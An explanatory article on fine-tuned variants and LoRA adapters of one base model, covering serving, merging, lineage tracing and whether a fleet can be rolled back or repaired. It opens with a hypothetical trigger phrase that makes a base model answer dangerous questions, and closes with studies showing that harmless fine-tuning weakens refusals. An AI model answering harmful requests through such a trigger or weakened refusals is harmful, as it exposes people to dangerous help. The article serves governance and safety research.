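# Fine-tuned variants and adapters: can many versions of one AI model be rolled back or repaired together?

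## What base models, fine-tuned variants and adapters are

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, specific set of data. Companies fine-tune models because building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while teaching an existing one to write in a firm's house style may take a few hours on a single chip. The trained model a customer starts from is the base model. Any deployed model fine-tuned from it is a variant, and all the variants of one base model make up its fleet.

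Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers who have each trained their own version of the same base model. One of them, an insurer, has trained its version on several years of claims letters. The provider's engineers then discover that a certain odd phrase, typed anywhere in a request, makes the base model answer dangerous questions it normally refuses. If the base model were the only model, the engineers could restore last month's version while they look for a fix. But the insurer and the other 1,999 customers all use models trained from the base model. Restoring an older base model won't by itself give any of them a sound version of their own model, and a corrected base model may not either.

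A provider could in principle retrain every customized version whenever the base model is updated. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on this kind of maintenance, puts the training time at about four hours per version on one Nvidia A100 chip. Retraining 2,000 versions would therefore take roughly 8,000 chip-hours for each update. It would also require 2,000 sets of training data, which the provider may not have.

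### Weights and full fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. An algorithm sets them during training by feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights a little when the output is wrong. To fix a flaw in the model, engineers have to change weights, usually a great many of them and usually by training the model further, because there is no faulty line of code to look up and correct.

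The first and largest round of training is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The report uses "base model" only for the result of this stage, before the developer has refined it. People who sell or buy fine-tuning use the term more loosely, for whatever finished model the customer started training from. The looser sense is the useful one for discussing what later happened to the customer's version.

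In full fine-tuning, the customer's training may change every weight in the model, so the customer ends up with a second model as large as the first. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, the change also consists of 175 billion numbers. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), one copy of GPT-3 took about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes. Each weight in the new model is the old weight plus some change, stored as a single number, so the file has no separate part that holds the customer's training and could be removed.

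### How an adapter works

An adapter avoids both problems. It is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behavior while the base weights stay as they are. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft. For a layer with weight matrix W, it works like this:

layer output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the list of k numbers that enters the layer, and W is a table with d rows and k columns. On its own the base model would put out Wx, a list of d numbers. The adapter adds a second route. Matrix A, of size r×k, squeezes the k incoming numbers into only r numbers; matrix B, of size d×r, spreads those r numbers out to d again; and the layer adds the result to Wx. While the customer trains, W stays frozen and only A and B change. B starts out as all zeros, so before the first training step the variant behaves exactly like its base.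 (In practice the software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The method needs fewer numbers when r, the rank, is small. Changing W directly takes d×k numbers, while A and B together have r×(d+k). For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, a full change has 4 million entries, but at rank 16 the two thin matrices have only 64,000. The advantage shrinks as r grows and disappears at rank 1,000. The method therefore assumes that a small r is enough, meaning that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix it applies to. This held for the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried on GPT-3, where a rank of one or two could suffice in matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

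An adapter for a whole model has one pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix that the customer wants to adapt. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalized models on phones, gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion weights in 28 layers. A rank-16 adapter on every projection (the matrices in each layer that W stands for above) has 17.4 million parameters, about 1% of the base. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up 35 megabytes and the base about 3.4 gigabytes. If the provider with 2,000 customers used this model, the base and all the adapters would fit in roughly 73 gigabytes, while 2,000 fully fine-tuned copies would need 6.8 terabytes.

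In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of the kind customers usually have, and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so a repair that works on one kind of variant can't be assumed to work on the other.

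Because adapters are small, one server can load the base weights once, keep many customers' adapters in memory, and answer requests for all of those customers in the same batch. To the provider, the insurer's "model" is a 35-megabyte file plus base weights that other customers also use. The file is useless without the base weights. Engineers trained A and B to correct the output of one particular W, so an old adapter often works badly on a new W.

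### Separate and merged adapters

The provider can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base model. To merge it, the provider computes W + BA once for each adapted matrix and saves the results as the new weights. The result is called a merged adapter, but it looks like any other complete model and is as large as one.

A merged model answers faster because it no longer has a second route through A and B, and any software that can run the base model can run it. However, a merged variant can no longer share one copy of the base model with other variants. Hu and colleagues noted that once each customer's BA is merged into W, it is hard to process requests from different customers together.

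Merging also affects how easily someone can remove the customer's training. Because (W + BA) − BA = W, anyone who has the merged model and kept the adapter can recover the base model, apart from small rounding errors. Anyone who kept the base can subtract it to recover the adapter's contribution. But someone with only the merged model can't tell how much of each weight came from the base and how much from the adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's widely used adapter software, describes separate commands for removing and merging adapters. One deletes a separate adapter and leaves the base behind. Another merges the adapter but keeps a copy of its weights, so that a later command can undo the merge. A third produces a standalone model by merging the adapter without keeping it in memory. Undoing that merge depends on whether the original files still exist on disk.

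### Hosted and downloaded variants

Whose computer the variant runs on matters just as much. A hosted variant stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends requests to it over the internet. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning on these terms. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until the company retires the base model, when the variants stop working too. This doesn't require any action from the customers.

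A customer who downloads a variant has their own copy of the file. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a training service called Tinker, lets customers train an adapter on its machines and then download the weights. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* explains how a customer can then fetch the base model from a public website, merge the adapter into it, and save the result as a model that no longer involves LoRA. The customer can also publish that model for others to copy. If Thinking Machines later learned of a flaw in the base model, it could tell its customers and stop offering the base for new training, but it could not turn off the existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of models with downloadable weights, says of such models generally that once released, "they cannot be recalled".

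Some variants sit between the two. On the phones that Chen and colleagues studied, the vendor supplies the base model with the operating system and can replace it in an update. The phone trains a personal adapter on its owner's private data. That adapter never leaves the phone, so the vendor has never seen it.

In the opening case, whether the provider can detach the insurer's adapter depends on where the adapter is kept and whether it has been merged. If it is a separate file on the provider's server, the provider can detach it in moments and still have both the adapter and the base model. If the insurer downloaded the adapter, merged it into the base model and deleted the original, the provider has nothing to detach and may not even know that the model is still running.

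### Known-good versions

Software teams recover from bad releases by restoring a known-good version, which is an earlier version that they tested, found acceptable and kept. They can't rely on an old version that nobody tested, or restore one that somebody deleted to save space, even if it passed every test.

In a fleet, a known-good version of the base model does not count as a known-good version of the variants built on it. The provider presumably tested its base model, W, before release, but the insurer runs W + BA. Confidence in that combination has to come from testing the combination, which the insurer may have done thoroughly, casually or not at all. In the worst case, the provider needs 2,000 more known-good versions, one per customer, each pairing a particular adapter with a particular base.

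### Withdrawing, reverting and repairing

People often use "roll back" for three operations with different results. Suppose the insurer trained its first variant in March and improved it in June with letters about a new kind of policy, and the provider hosts both versions.

If the provider withdraws the June variant, meaning that it stops serving it, the flaw becomes inaccessible at once, and so does everything the insurer trained. The insurer can switch to a general-purpose model. OpenAI suggested this when it scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other old models to shut down on October 23, 2026, and recommended a newer base model to replace each one. The replacement works, but it hasn't been trained on the customer's business. Experiments by Chen and colleagues give some idea of the loss. They moved 19 people's film-tagging models from Qwen3-1.7B to a newer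 base and gave each person the vendor's generic adapter in place of their own. Accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, and 18 of the 19 people were worse off. Retraining on the new base with each person's own tags brought accuracy to 2.4 points above the old level, so the new base didn't cause the drop. These were small models doing one narrow task, and an insurer might lose more or less.

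To revert a variant is to put it back to an earlier version. The insurer gets its March model again, which drafts ordinary claims letters well but doesn't cover the new policy. If the June training had caused the flaw, reverting would be an excellent remedy, because it is quick and inexpensive and the March version has already been tested. But the flaw was in the base model before any customer fine-tuned it. The March variant was made from the same base, so going back to it may well bring back the dangerous phrase. An earlier version helps only if it is older than the flaw, and no variant is when the flaw was already in the base it was made from.

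Repairing a variant means removing the flaw while keeping what the customer trained into it. The insurer would then have its June model, including the new policy, without the dangerous phrase. The insurer wants this option, but it is the hardest of the three to deliver. The provider might correct the base model and train the insurer's adapter again on top of it, which requires the claims letters. Or it might try to change the variant's weights directly, which could disturb what the June training added. Either way, the result is a new model. A provider that repairs all 2,000 variants therefore has 2,000 new models, and none of them is a known-good version until somebody has tested it.

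## How one base model becomes thousands of variants, and who keeps track of them

Before a provider can withdraw, revert or repair 2,000 variants, someone has to know that they exist, where they run and which base model each one came from. The insurer's variant is easy to find if the provider trained it and still hosts it, but a model that a stranger downloaded, trained at home and uploaded under a new name is much harder. Most variants come from four places: fine-tuning services that model providers run, companies that train open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) for their own use, public hubs, and products that train a separate adapter for each user.

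### Fine-tuning services

When customers fine-tune a model through a provider's service, the provider hosts the resulting variants and holds their weights. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of companies had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to company figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses*. That is dozens or even hundreds of models per company, so many were presumably trial runs. OpenAI had also begun to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so a single job could produce several versions.

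OpenAI is closing this service in steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it did the same for organizations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing variants still stop working when OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 happens on January 14, 2027.

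*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which the company explained its decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones did, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. (A prompt-based approach puts the customer's instructions and examples into each request and doesn't change the weights.) In 2025, OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses and comparing it to having a suit tailored. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, one customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, which is compatible with the company's explanation.

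If the insurer can get good claims letters by prompting the base model, it no longer needs a variant. It would then start using a corrected base model on the day the provider installed it. The insurer would still have to check that its prompt worked with the new model, but it would have no weights to move or retrain.

OpenAI's decision is decent evidence that many customers of one hosted service could manage without fine-tuning, but weak evidence about anyone else. Sawers points out that LoRA training on open-weight models is unaffected, and that in May 2026 customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into a model's prompt, so the article's broader claim that the industry is moving away from training deserves some caution.

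### Companies that train open-weight models

Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, believes a small group of companies, including the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. The small group uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

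A company can work this way without its own data center. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service in which the customer writes the training procedure and Together AI runs the machines. (Post-training is any training after pre-training, including fine-tuning.) Customers start from open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi and end up with "custom models you own". They can run the resulting models anywhere without informing the original model's developer.

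For the same reason, outsiders can't count these variants. Research systems give some idea of how quickly they can pile up. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that MinT, a 2026 platform that manages adapters during reinforcement learning, has a catalog of a million adapter revisions. MinT's serving tests kept only 64 of those revisions ready for use. Most of the million are better thought of as training steps than as products, but each is a version that someone could go back to.

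### Public hubs

Hugging Face runs the largest public model hub, a site where anyone can upload models for others to download. The uploader, Hugging Face and every downloader each have a copy of the weights. When Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the hub in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, it held 1.86 million models. The following year, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected a snapshot of 2,942,466 models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Uploaders added about 101,000 models in 2022, 1,146,000 in 2025, and another 632,000 in the part of 2026 that the snapshot covers. These figures give no sign that OpenAI's customers are representative of people who work with open-weight models, although an upload doesn't prove that anyone uses the model. The part of the study limited to models with more than 100 downloads included only 97,940 models,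 about one in thirty.

The total also includes original base models, duplicates and models unrelated to language. A better measure of a fleet is the number of variants per base. On November 24, 2026, Kliukovkin searched the hub for adapters of seven widely used base models and found 8,530 repositories, or roughly 1,200 per base. A popular open-weight model can easily have a thousand public adapters, not counting full fine-tunes or private variants. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven of the main weight matrices in each layer. The count is somewhat inflated, since ten uploaders accounted for 32% of the sample and Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates or successive checkpoints from the same training run.

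The number of variants found on a hub depends on the rules for counting them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its listed base is on the report's own list of models. It also leaves out re-uploads in formats meant for running models on personal computers. Leaving these out makes sense when measuring how much new work people do with a base model, but a recall would need to include them, because a re-uploaded copy of a flawed model has the same flaw.

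### Adapters for individual users

A product that trains an adapter for each user could have the most variants of all, one per user. The adapters may sit on the company's servers or, as in the phone study by Chen and colleagues, on devices where the vendor never sees them. In that case, the vendor may know how many phones have the feature switched on but nothing about the adapters themselves.

Storing a private adapter for everyone becomes expensive, and Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, asked how much of each adapter is really personal. Their formula for the storage that N users need is:

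S(N) = 2(P_shared + N·P_user) bytes

P_shared is the number of trained parameters that all users share, and P_user is the number that each user needs separately. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes two bytes. The formula leaves out the frozen base model because every method needs it.

OPPU, an existing method, trains a private LoRA for each user. Each LoRA has 4.19 million parameters and takes up 8.39 megabytes, on top of 12.58 megabytes of shared parameters, so 2,000 users need about 16.8 gigabytes. Sui and colleagues propose LINEUP, which has a much larger shared part of 151.23 megabytes but stores only eight numbers, or 16 bytes, for each user, so 2,000 users need about 151.3 megabytes. LINEUP takes less storage than OPPU from the 17th user on, and less than PerFit, which stores 1.57 megabytes per user, from the 95th.

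The case for describing a person's habits with only eight numbers starts with an experiment on ordinary private adapters. Sui and colleagues looked for patterns that recur in the weight changes of different users. They took 32 directions (independent ways in which an adapter can change a layer's output) from one group's adapters, 0.8% of the number available. Those directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the weight changes in other users' adapters, measured by their squared size, while 32 random directions accounted for less than 1%. A few dozen shared patterns could therefore supply more than half of what each private adapter had learned.

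LINEUP learns a bank of 32 small LoRA pieces from many users at once. When a new user sends a request, the system does the following:

1. It uses the person's history to pick out 4 or 16 candidate pieces, depending on the task.
2. It uses the request itself to decide how strongly to apply up to four of them.
3. It adds a small correction to the signals inside the model. All users have the same set of possible corrections, and the eight personal numbers determine which mixture a user gets.

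On a film-tagging task, LINEUP was right 64.5% of the time, against 61.9% for the private adapters. Without the eight-number correction, its accuracy was still 63.4%. When the researchers also replaced the choice based on history with a random set of candidates, accuracy dropped to 49.7%, so choosing suitable shared pieces improved accuracy much more than the correction did.

The tests used Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small model, with about 100 test users for most tasks and a separate bank for each task. The storage formula also counts only trained parameters, so it leaves out the summary of each user's history that LINEUP needs. That summary has 256 numbers and would take about 512 bytes if the provider stored it, which is 32 times as much as the personal code but still far less than 8.39 megabytes.

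With private adapters, an engineer can replace one user's file without affecting the other 1,999. In a system with a shared bank, such as LINEUP, any change to the bank could alter results for all 2,000 users at once, so a single edit could fix a problem for everyone or introduce one. The personal codes may also no longer fit the changed bank, because the system tuned them while the bank stayed fixed.

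### One server, many adapters

A server that stores 2,000 adapters must also apply the right one to each request without slowing everyone down. Two research systems from late 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, established how to do this. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many variants of one base model, and most current practice still follows Punica and S-LoRA.

Suppose 30 requests arrive for 12 customers. Each request specifies which adapter to use. S-LoRA keeps every adapter in the machine's ordinary memory and copies those in use to the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The GPU passes all 30 inputs through the base matrix W in one large multiplication. A special routine then fetches the matching A and B for each input, calculates the 30 small corrections and adds them to the results. When GPU memory fills, current serving software typically removes the adapter that has gone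 unused the longest.

The extra arithmetic is small, about 1.6% for a rank-16 adapter on a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix. Loading adapters and managing memory can add more overhead than that, especially when requests keep arriving for adapters that aren't on the GPU.

S-LoRA's own code has not changed since January 2024, but companies now use other software that builds on its ideas. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs, let an operator load or unload an adapter while the server is running. KServe's documentation, by contrast, describes loading adapters only at startup, and llama.cpp accepts a different adapter with each request but does not process those requests in the same batch. Fully fine-tuned variants can also share a server. DeltaZip stores each one as a compressed difference from the base, and its designers tested it with 32 variants.

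S-LoRA's largest experiment used 2,000 adapters, but among the 47 serving systems whose designers stated a number, the median for the main experiment was 20. Researchers often reach the large totals by filling adapters with random numbers or making many copies of a few real ones. This hardly matters for measuring speed, but it does matter for testing methods that compress adapters, because real adapters have structure that random ones lack.

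Traffic in real services is also very uneven. The paper on LoRAServe, another system in the review, reports data on more than a thousand adapters deployed for one model in one region, where the five busiest received over 70% of the requests. A provider in that position could cover most of its traffic by testing five variants thoroughly, but the other thousand or so would each get so few requests that a fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

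The serving method can change what a variant does. Kliukovkin classed 25 of the 62 systems as approximate, meaning their outputs differ somewhat from those of the same adapters served in the ordinary way. Some of these systems compress many adapters together, and some stop applying the adapter partway through a request. If the insurer tested its variant on an exact server and the provider then moved it to an approximate one, the insurer would be using a combination it had never tested. A known-good version therefore has to include the serving method as well as the adapter and the base.

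Even when switching adapters is quick, it can create extra work for the server. As a model reads a conversation, the server saves intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Results saved under one adapter are generally invalid under another. If the provider replaced the insurer's June adapter with the March one mid-conversation, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation or risk mixing results from the two adapters.

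None of the reviewed systems addresses whether to admit an untrusted adapter. Their designers assume that whoever loads an adapter has already checked it.

### Variants made from other variants

People often train new variants from existing variants instead of directly from the base model. Suppose a consultancy trains an adapter on insurance documents, merges it into the base model W and publishes the result, W + B₁A₁. Our insurer downloads that model and trains its own adapter on top, so it runs W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. If the insurer removes its adapter, it gets back the consultancy's model, not W. The developer of W may never have heard of either company.

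Laufer and colleagues traced such a family for IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model on Hugging Face. The family spanned five generations and included 146 descendants of IBM's model. The model had 18 direct children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and one had far more descendants than the other. If someone introduced a flaw in that variant, it could affect a large part of the family but not most of the direct children.

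People also combine complete models. The simplest way is to average their weights, for example:

W_new = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

with α between 0 and 1. This is also called merging, but it differs from merging an adapter into its base because both ingredients are complete models, often by different people. It needs no training data and very little computing. The results are mixed. In the image models that Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, averaged, combining variants that differed only in their random starting settings sometimes helped, while combining variants that differed in other training settings nearly always made things worse.

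More elaborate merging methods have produced popular models. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a group of merged language models that had been downloaded more than 96,000 times by April 22, 2026. About 33,000 of those downloads were of the official files. The other two thirds were of versions that other people had made and uploaded, many of them quantized. If the developers found a serious fault and deleted their own files, the other versions would stay online until their uploaders or Hugging Face removed them.

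### Registries and model cards

Lineage, the record of which model came from which, matters partly because a model's flaws can pass to the variants built from it. The quality of the record depends mostly on who keeps it. A provider that trains and hosts variants can generate it automatically. OpenAI retires each fine-tuned model together with its base, so it must know which base each one has. To apply its July cutoff, OpenAI also had to know when each organization had last used a fine-tuned model. Customers see a small part of this record in the model name. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one user explains that each training job generates a name, which the customer then puts in every request.

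On Hugging Face, uploaders provide the record. They can add a tag that names the base model and shows whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. They can also write a model card, a page that describes the model and its uses. Both are optional. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that the platform cannot check whether an uploader has named the right base model.

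Many uploaders write little or nothing about their models. Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words, and cards tended to become shorter and more formulaic from parent to child. Licenses also changed, sometimes departing from the parent's terms, so even information that a child model should inherit isn't reliably passed on.

Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to check the documentation of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On average, these models had 19.5% of the model-card information the tool looked for. About 39% listed a training dataset, 25% gave training settings, and 73% had a license. These results suggest that someone who finds an affected variant will often have trouble working out how its maker trained it. The 19.5% average doesn't measure how many uploaders named the correct base model.

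The weakness of these tags also affects research on lineage. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model's ancestors, including through three rounds of fine-tuning. Its developers test the method on models whose ancestors are known from the same Hugging Face tags. They leave out models without a tag, so the test excludes the models for which the method would be most useful.

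### Working out parentage from the models themselves

When records are missing, an investigator can compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a variant stays numerically close to its base. Falk and colleagues trained ten image models from scratch and made 24 variants of each. The average distance between a variant and its own base was 325, compared with 2,753 between different bases. An investigator who has the weights should usually be able to use a gap that large to tell which of several bases a variant came from.

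The order of descent within a family is harder to establish. MoTHer, an earlier method by other researchers, links models whose weights are close and uses the statistical shape of the weights to decide which is the parent. Falk and colleagues tested it on ten base models with twelve descendants each and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the true links and names few false ones. MoTHer scored 0.82 when the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, but 0.09 when they included siblings that differed only in their random seed. It scored 0.08 with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and zero with different optimizers (the algorithms that calculate those steps).

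Its plain accuracy stayed above 98% in every test, but that reveals little because almost all possible pairs are unrelated. Among 130 models there are 16,770 possible parent-child pairs, and only 120 are real. A method that labeled every pair "unrelated" would be right more than 99% of the time.

These were small image models, and the siblings were all trained on the same data, whereas the insurer and the provider's other customers used different data. The result is more worrying when one customer has several versions. If the insurer ran the same training job five times with slightly different settings and lost its notes, it might not be able to tell which version came from which by comparing the weights.

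Ogawa and colleagues addressed the case where an investigator can't see the weights. Their method, TRACE, needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probabilities it assigns to them, and the model's children inherit part of that increase. Suppose someone trains a base on math problems to make model F, then trains F on translation to make model M. M assigns much higher probabilities to translation examples than F does, and about the same probabilities to math examples. Because translation examples are less probable under F than under M, F can't be M's child. Both kinds of example are more probable under M than under the base, which suggests that a step is missing between those two models.

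The main version, TRACE-Edge, turns this into a score for every possible parent F and child M:

s(F → M) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ is the average change in log-probability for one task from F to M. δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest. The score is high when exactly one task has improved and the others have barely changed, as expected between a parent and its child. An algorithm then picks the family tree with the highest total score. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

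The researchers built 25 family trees, each with seven or nine language models, and counted how often each method identified the right parent. They ran every test twice, once with the models' training examples and once with similar examples that the models had not trained on.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Right parent, actual training examples | Right parent, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
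| Assume every model came directly from the base | The identity of the base | 32% | 32% |
| Link the models whose outputs are most alike | Outputs | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | Probabilities | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | Probabilities | 74% | 56% |

Both versions of TRACE clearly beat random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. But they work much better with the actual training examples, such as the insurer's claims letters, which an outside investigator usually won't have. With similar examples instead, TRACE-Edge fell to 23% on trees built from an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Assuming that every model came straight from the base was right more often on those trees, at 33%.

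The researchers also made the problem easier than it would be on a public hub. The investigator knew every training task, no model in the family was missing, and all the models had the same training settings. When the researchers did use the weights, linking the closest models found every parent-child connection in all the trees, though not its direction. This result contrasts sharply with MoTHer's failures on Falk's image models. The most likely explanation is that the models in Ogawa's trees learned from different datasets, which separated them more clearly.

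A third approach suits ownership disputes better than searches. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, assume that a developer suspects a particular model of being an unauthorized copy and has obtained its weights, perhaps through a court. The investigator calculates a third set of weights:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_parent − θ_child

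where θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent's own training began. The resulting model should contain whatever the child lost or changed when it moved away from its parent. The investigator then gives the same test inputs to all three models and converts their responses into lists of numbers. If the parent's list roughly equals the child's list plus the third model's, the claimed relationship passes. The method is meant to work even if the copier has deleted some weights or fine-tuned the model several times to disguise it. But Shang and colleagues prove only that a true child must pass, and not that every model that passes is a true child. The test also needs θ₀, which normally only the parent's developer has, so nobody could use it to search three million public models for descendants of a flawed one.

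Merged models are a problem for all of this. Ogawa and colleagues exclude them because each model in a family tree has only one parent, and a merged model has at least two. An investigator who ran TRACE on a merged model anyway would get one parent and no sign that there were others. If one of the missing parents was flawed, the merged model would not appear on the list of variants to check.

Models trained on another model's outputs may be even harder to trace. Suppose a company has the insurer's variant write 100,000 letters and uses them to train a model from a different family. The new model may pick up some of the variant's behavior, but it starts from the other family's weights. Comparing weights would identify that family and reveal nothing about the insurer's variant. TRACE isn't designed for this case either, since Ogawa and colleagues count a model as a parent only if the child's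 training started from its weights. The company could disclose the connection in Hugging Face's base-model field, which also covers this kind of training according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, but it would have to publish the model there and choose to fill in the field.

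## What a variant keeps of its base model and what it loses

Once the provider has traced the insurer's variant to its base model, it knows where to look for inherited faults but not how the variant behaves now. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers publish a safety card with each model, including a warning that the test results apply only to that release and that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to models made from it. Experiments since 2023 support the warning, showing that fine-tuning can weaken a base model's safeguards, such as its refusals, and leave its flaws in place.

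### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pre-training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how further training by a well-meaning customer affects those refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers rated 5.

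Training on Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a customer who checked only a few topics could easily have missed the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 of them added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

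The effect persists in newer models. In the *SafeGene* (2026) tests on five model families and four ordinary tasks, the average share of successful attacks rose from 32.2% before fine-tuning to 39.9% after.

*DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal signals still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signals associated with complying had grown stronger. This suggests that the models had not forgotten which requests are dangerous. If that holds generally, a repair would have to restore the link between recognizing a dangerous request and refusing it, but wouldn't have to reteach the variant what is dangerous.

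### Variants of one base can differ widely

The average increase is eight points, but the change varies widely between variants. The provider therefore can't get a fair estimate for all of them by testing the base model and allowing a margin for fine-tuning.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, made 351 variants of six small models. Their training data consisted of 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, plus translations into eight other languages. They then measured how many of 440 harmful requests each variant complied with. Here are some of the results for requests in English, averaged over three training runs:

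| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The same 1,000 examples more than doubled Gemma's rate and hardly changed Llama's. Qwen's rate fell, but the model also became worse at answering harmless requests, so the drop may only reflect a general decline in its abilities. Gentler training settings reduced Gemma's increase but did not eliminate it (44.1% after English data).

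The larger models, with three or four billion weights, changed less on English requests, but some of their changes were easy to overlook. Training Gemma-3-4B on Portuguese data made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. An English test would have missed this increase, since the model's English results generally improved after training in other languages. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) therefore recommends repeating the safety tests in every language a variant will serve, including languages that don't appear in its training data. Tests of general ability can't replace these safety tests, because Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in ability and changes in safety.

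Chance also affects how much of its base model's safety a variant keeps. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes repeated training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that spread came from randomness in the answers. So if the provider retrained the insurer's variant on the same claims letters, it could not assume that the new variant was as safe as the old one.

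Fine-tuning does not always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets, each with four adapter settings, and tested them after every epoch on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety usually fell during the first two epochs and then recovered. After five epochs, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before, and a Qwen model with four billion was safer.

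Their results also give a reason to distrust some of the safety scores in this field. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard, a model that many researchers use to judge safety automatically, labeled many of those letters unsafe. These variants were broken, but their one-letter replies weren't dangerous. The choice of harmful requests used for testing could also change whether a variant looked better or worse than its base. A record that lists a variant as known-good should therefore name the tests it passed, the languages they covered and the judge that scored them.

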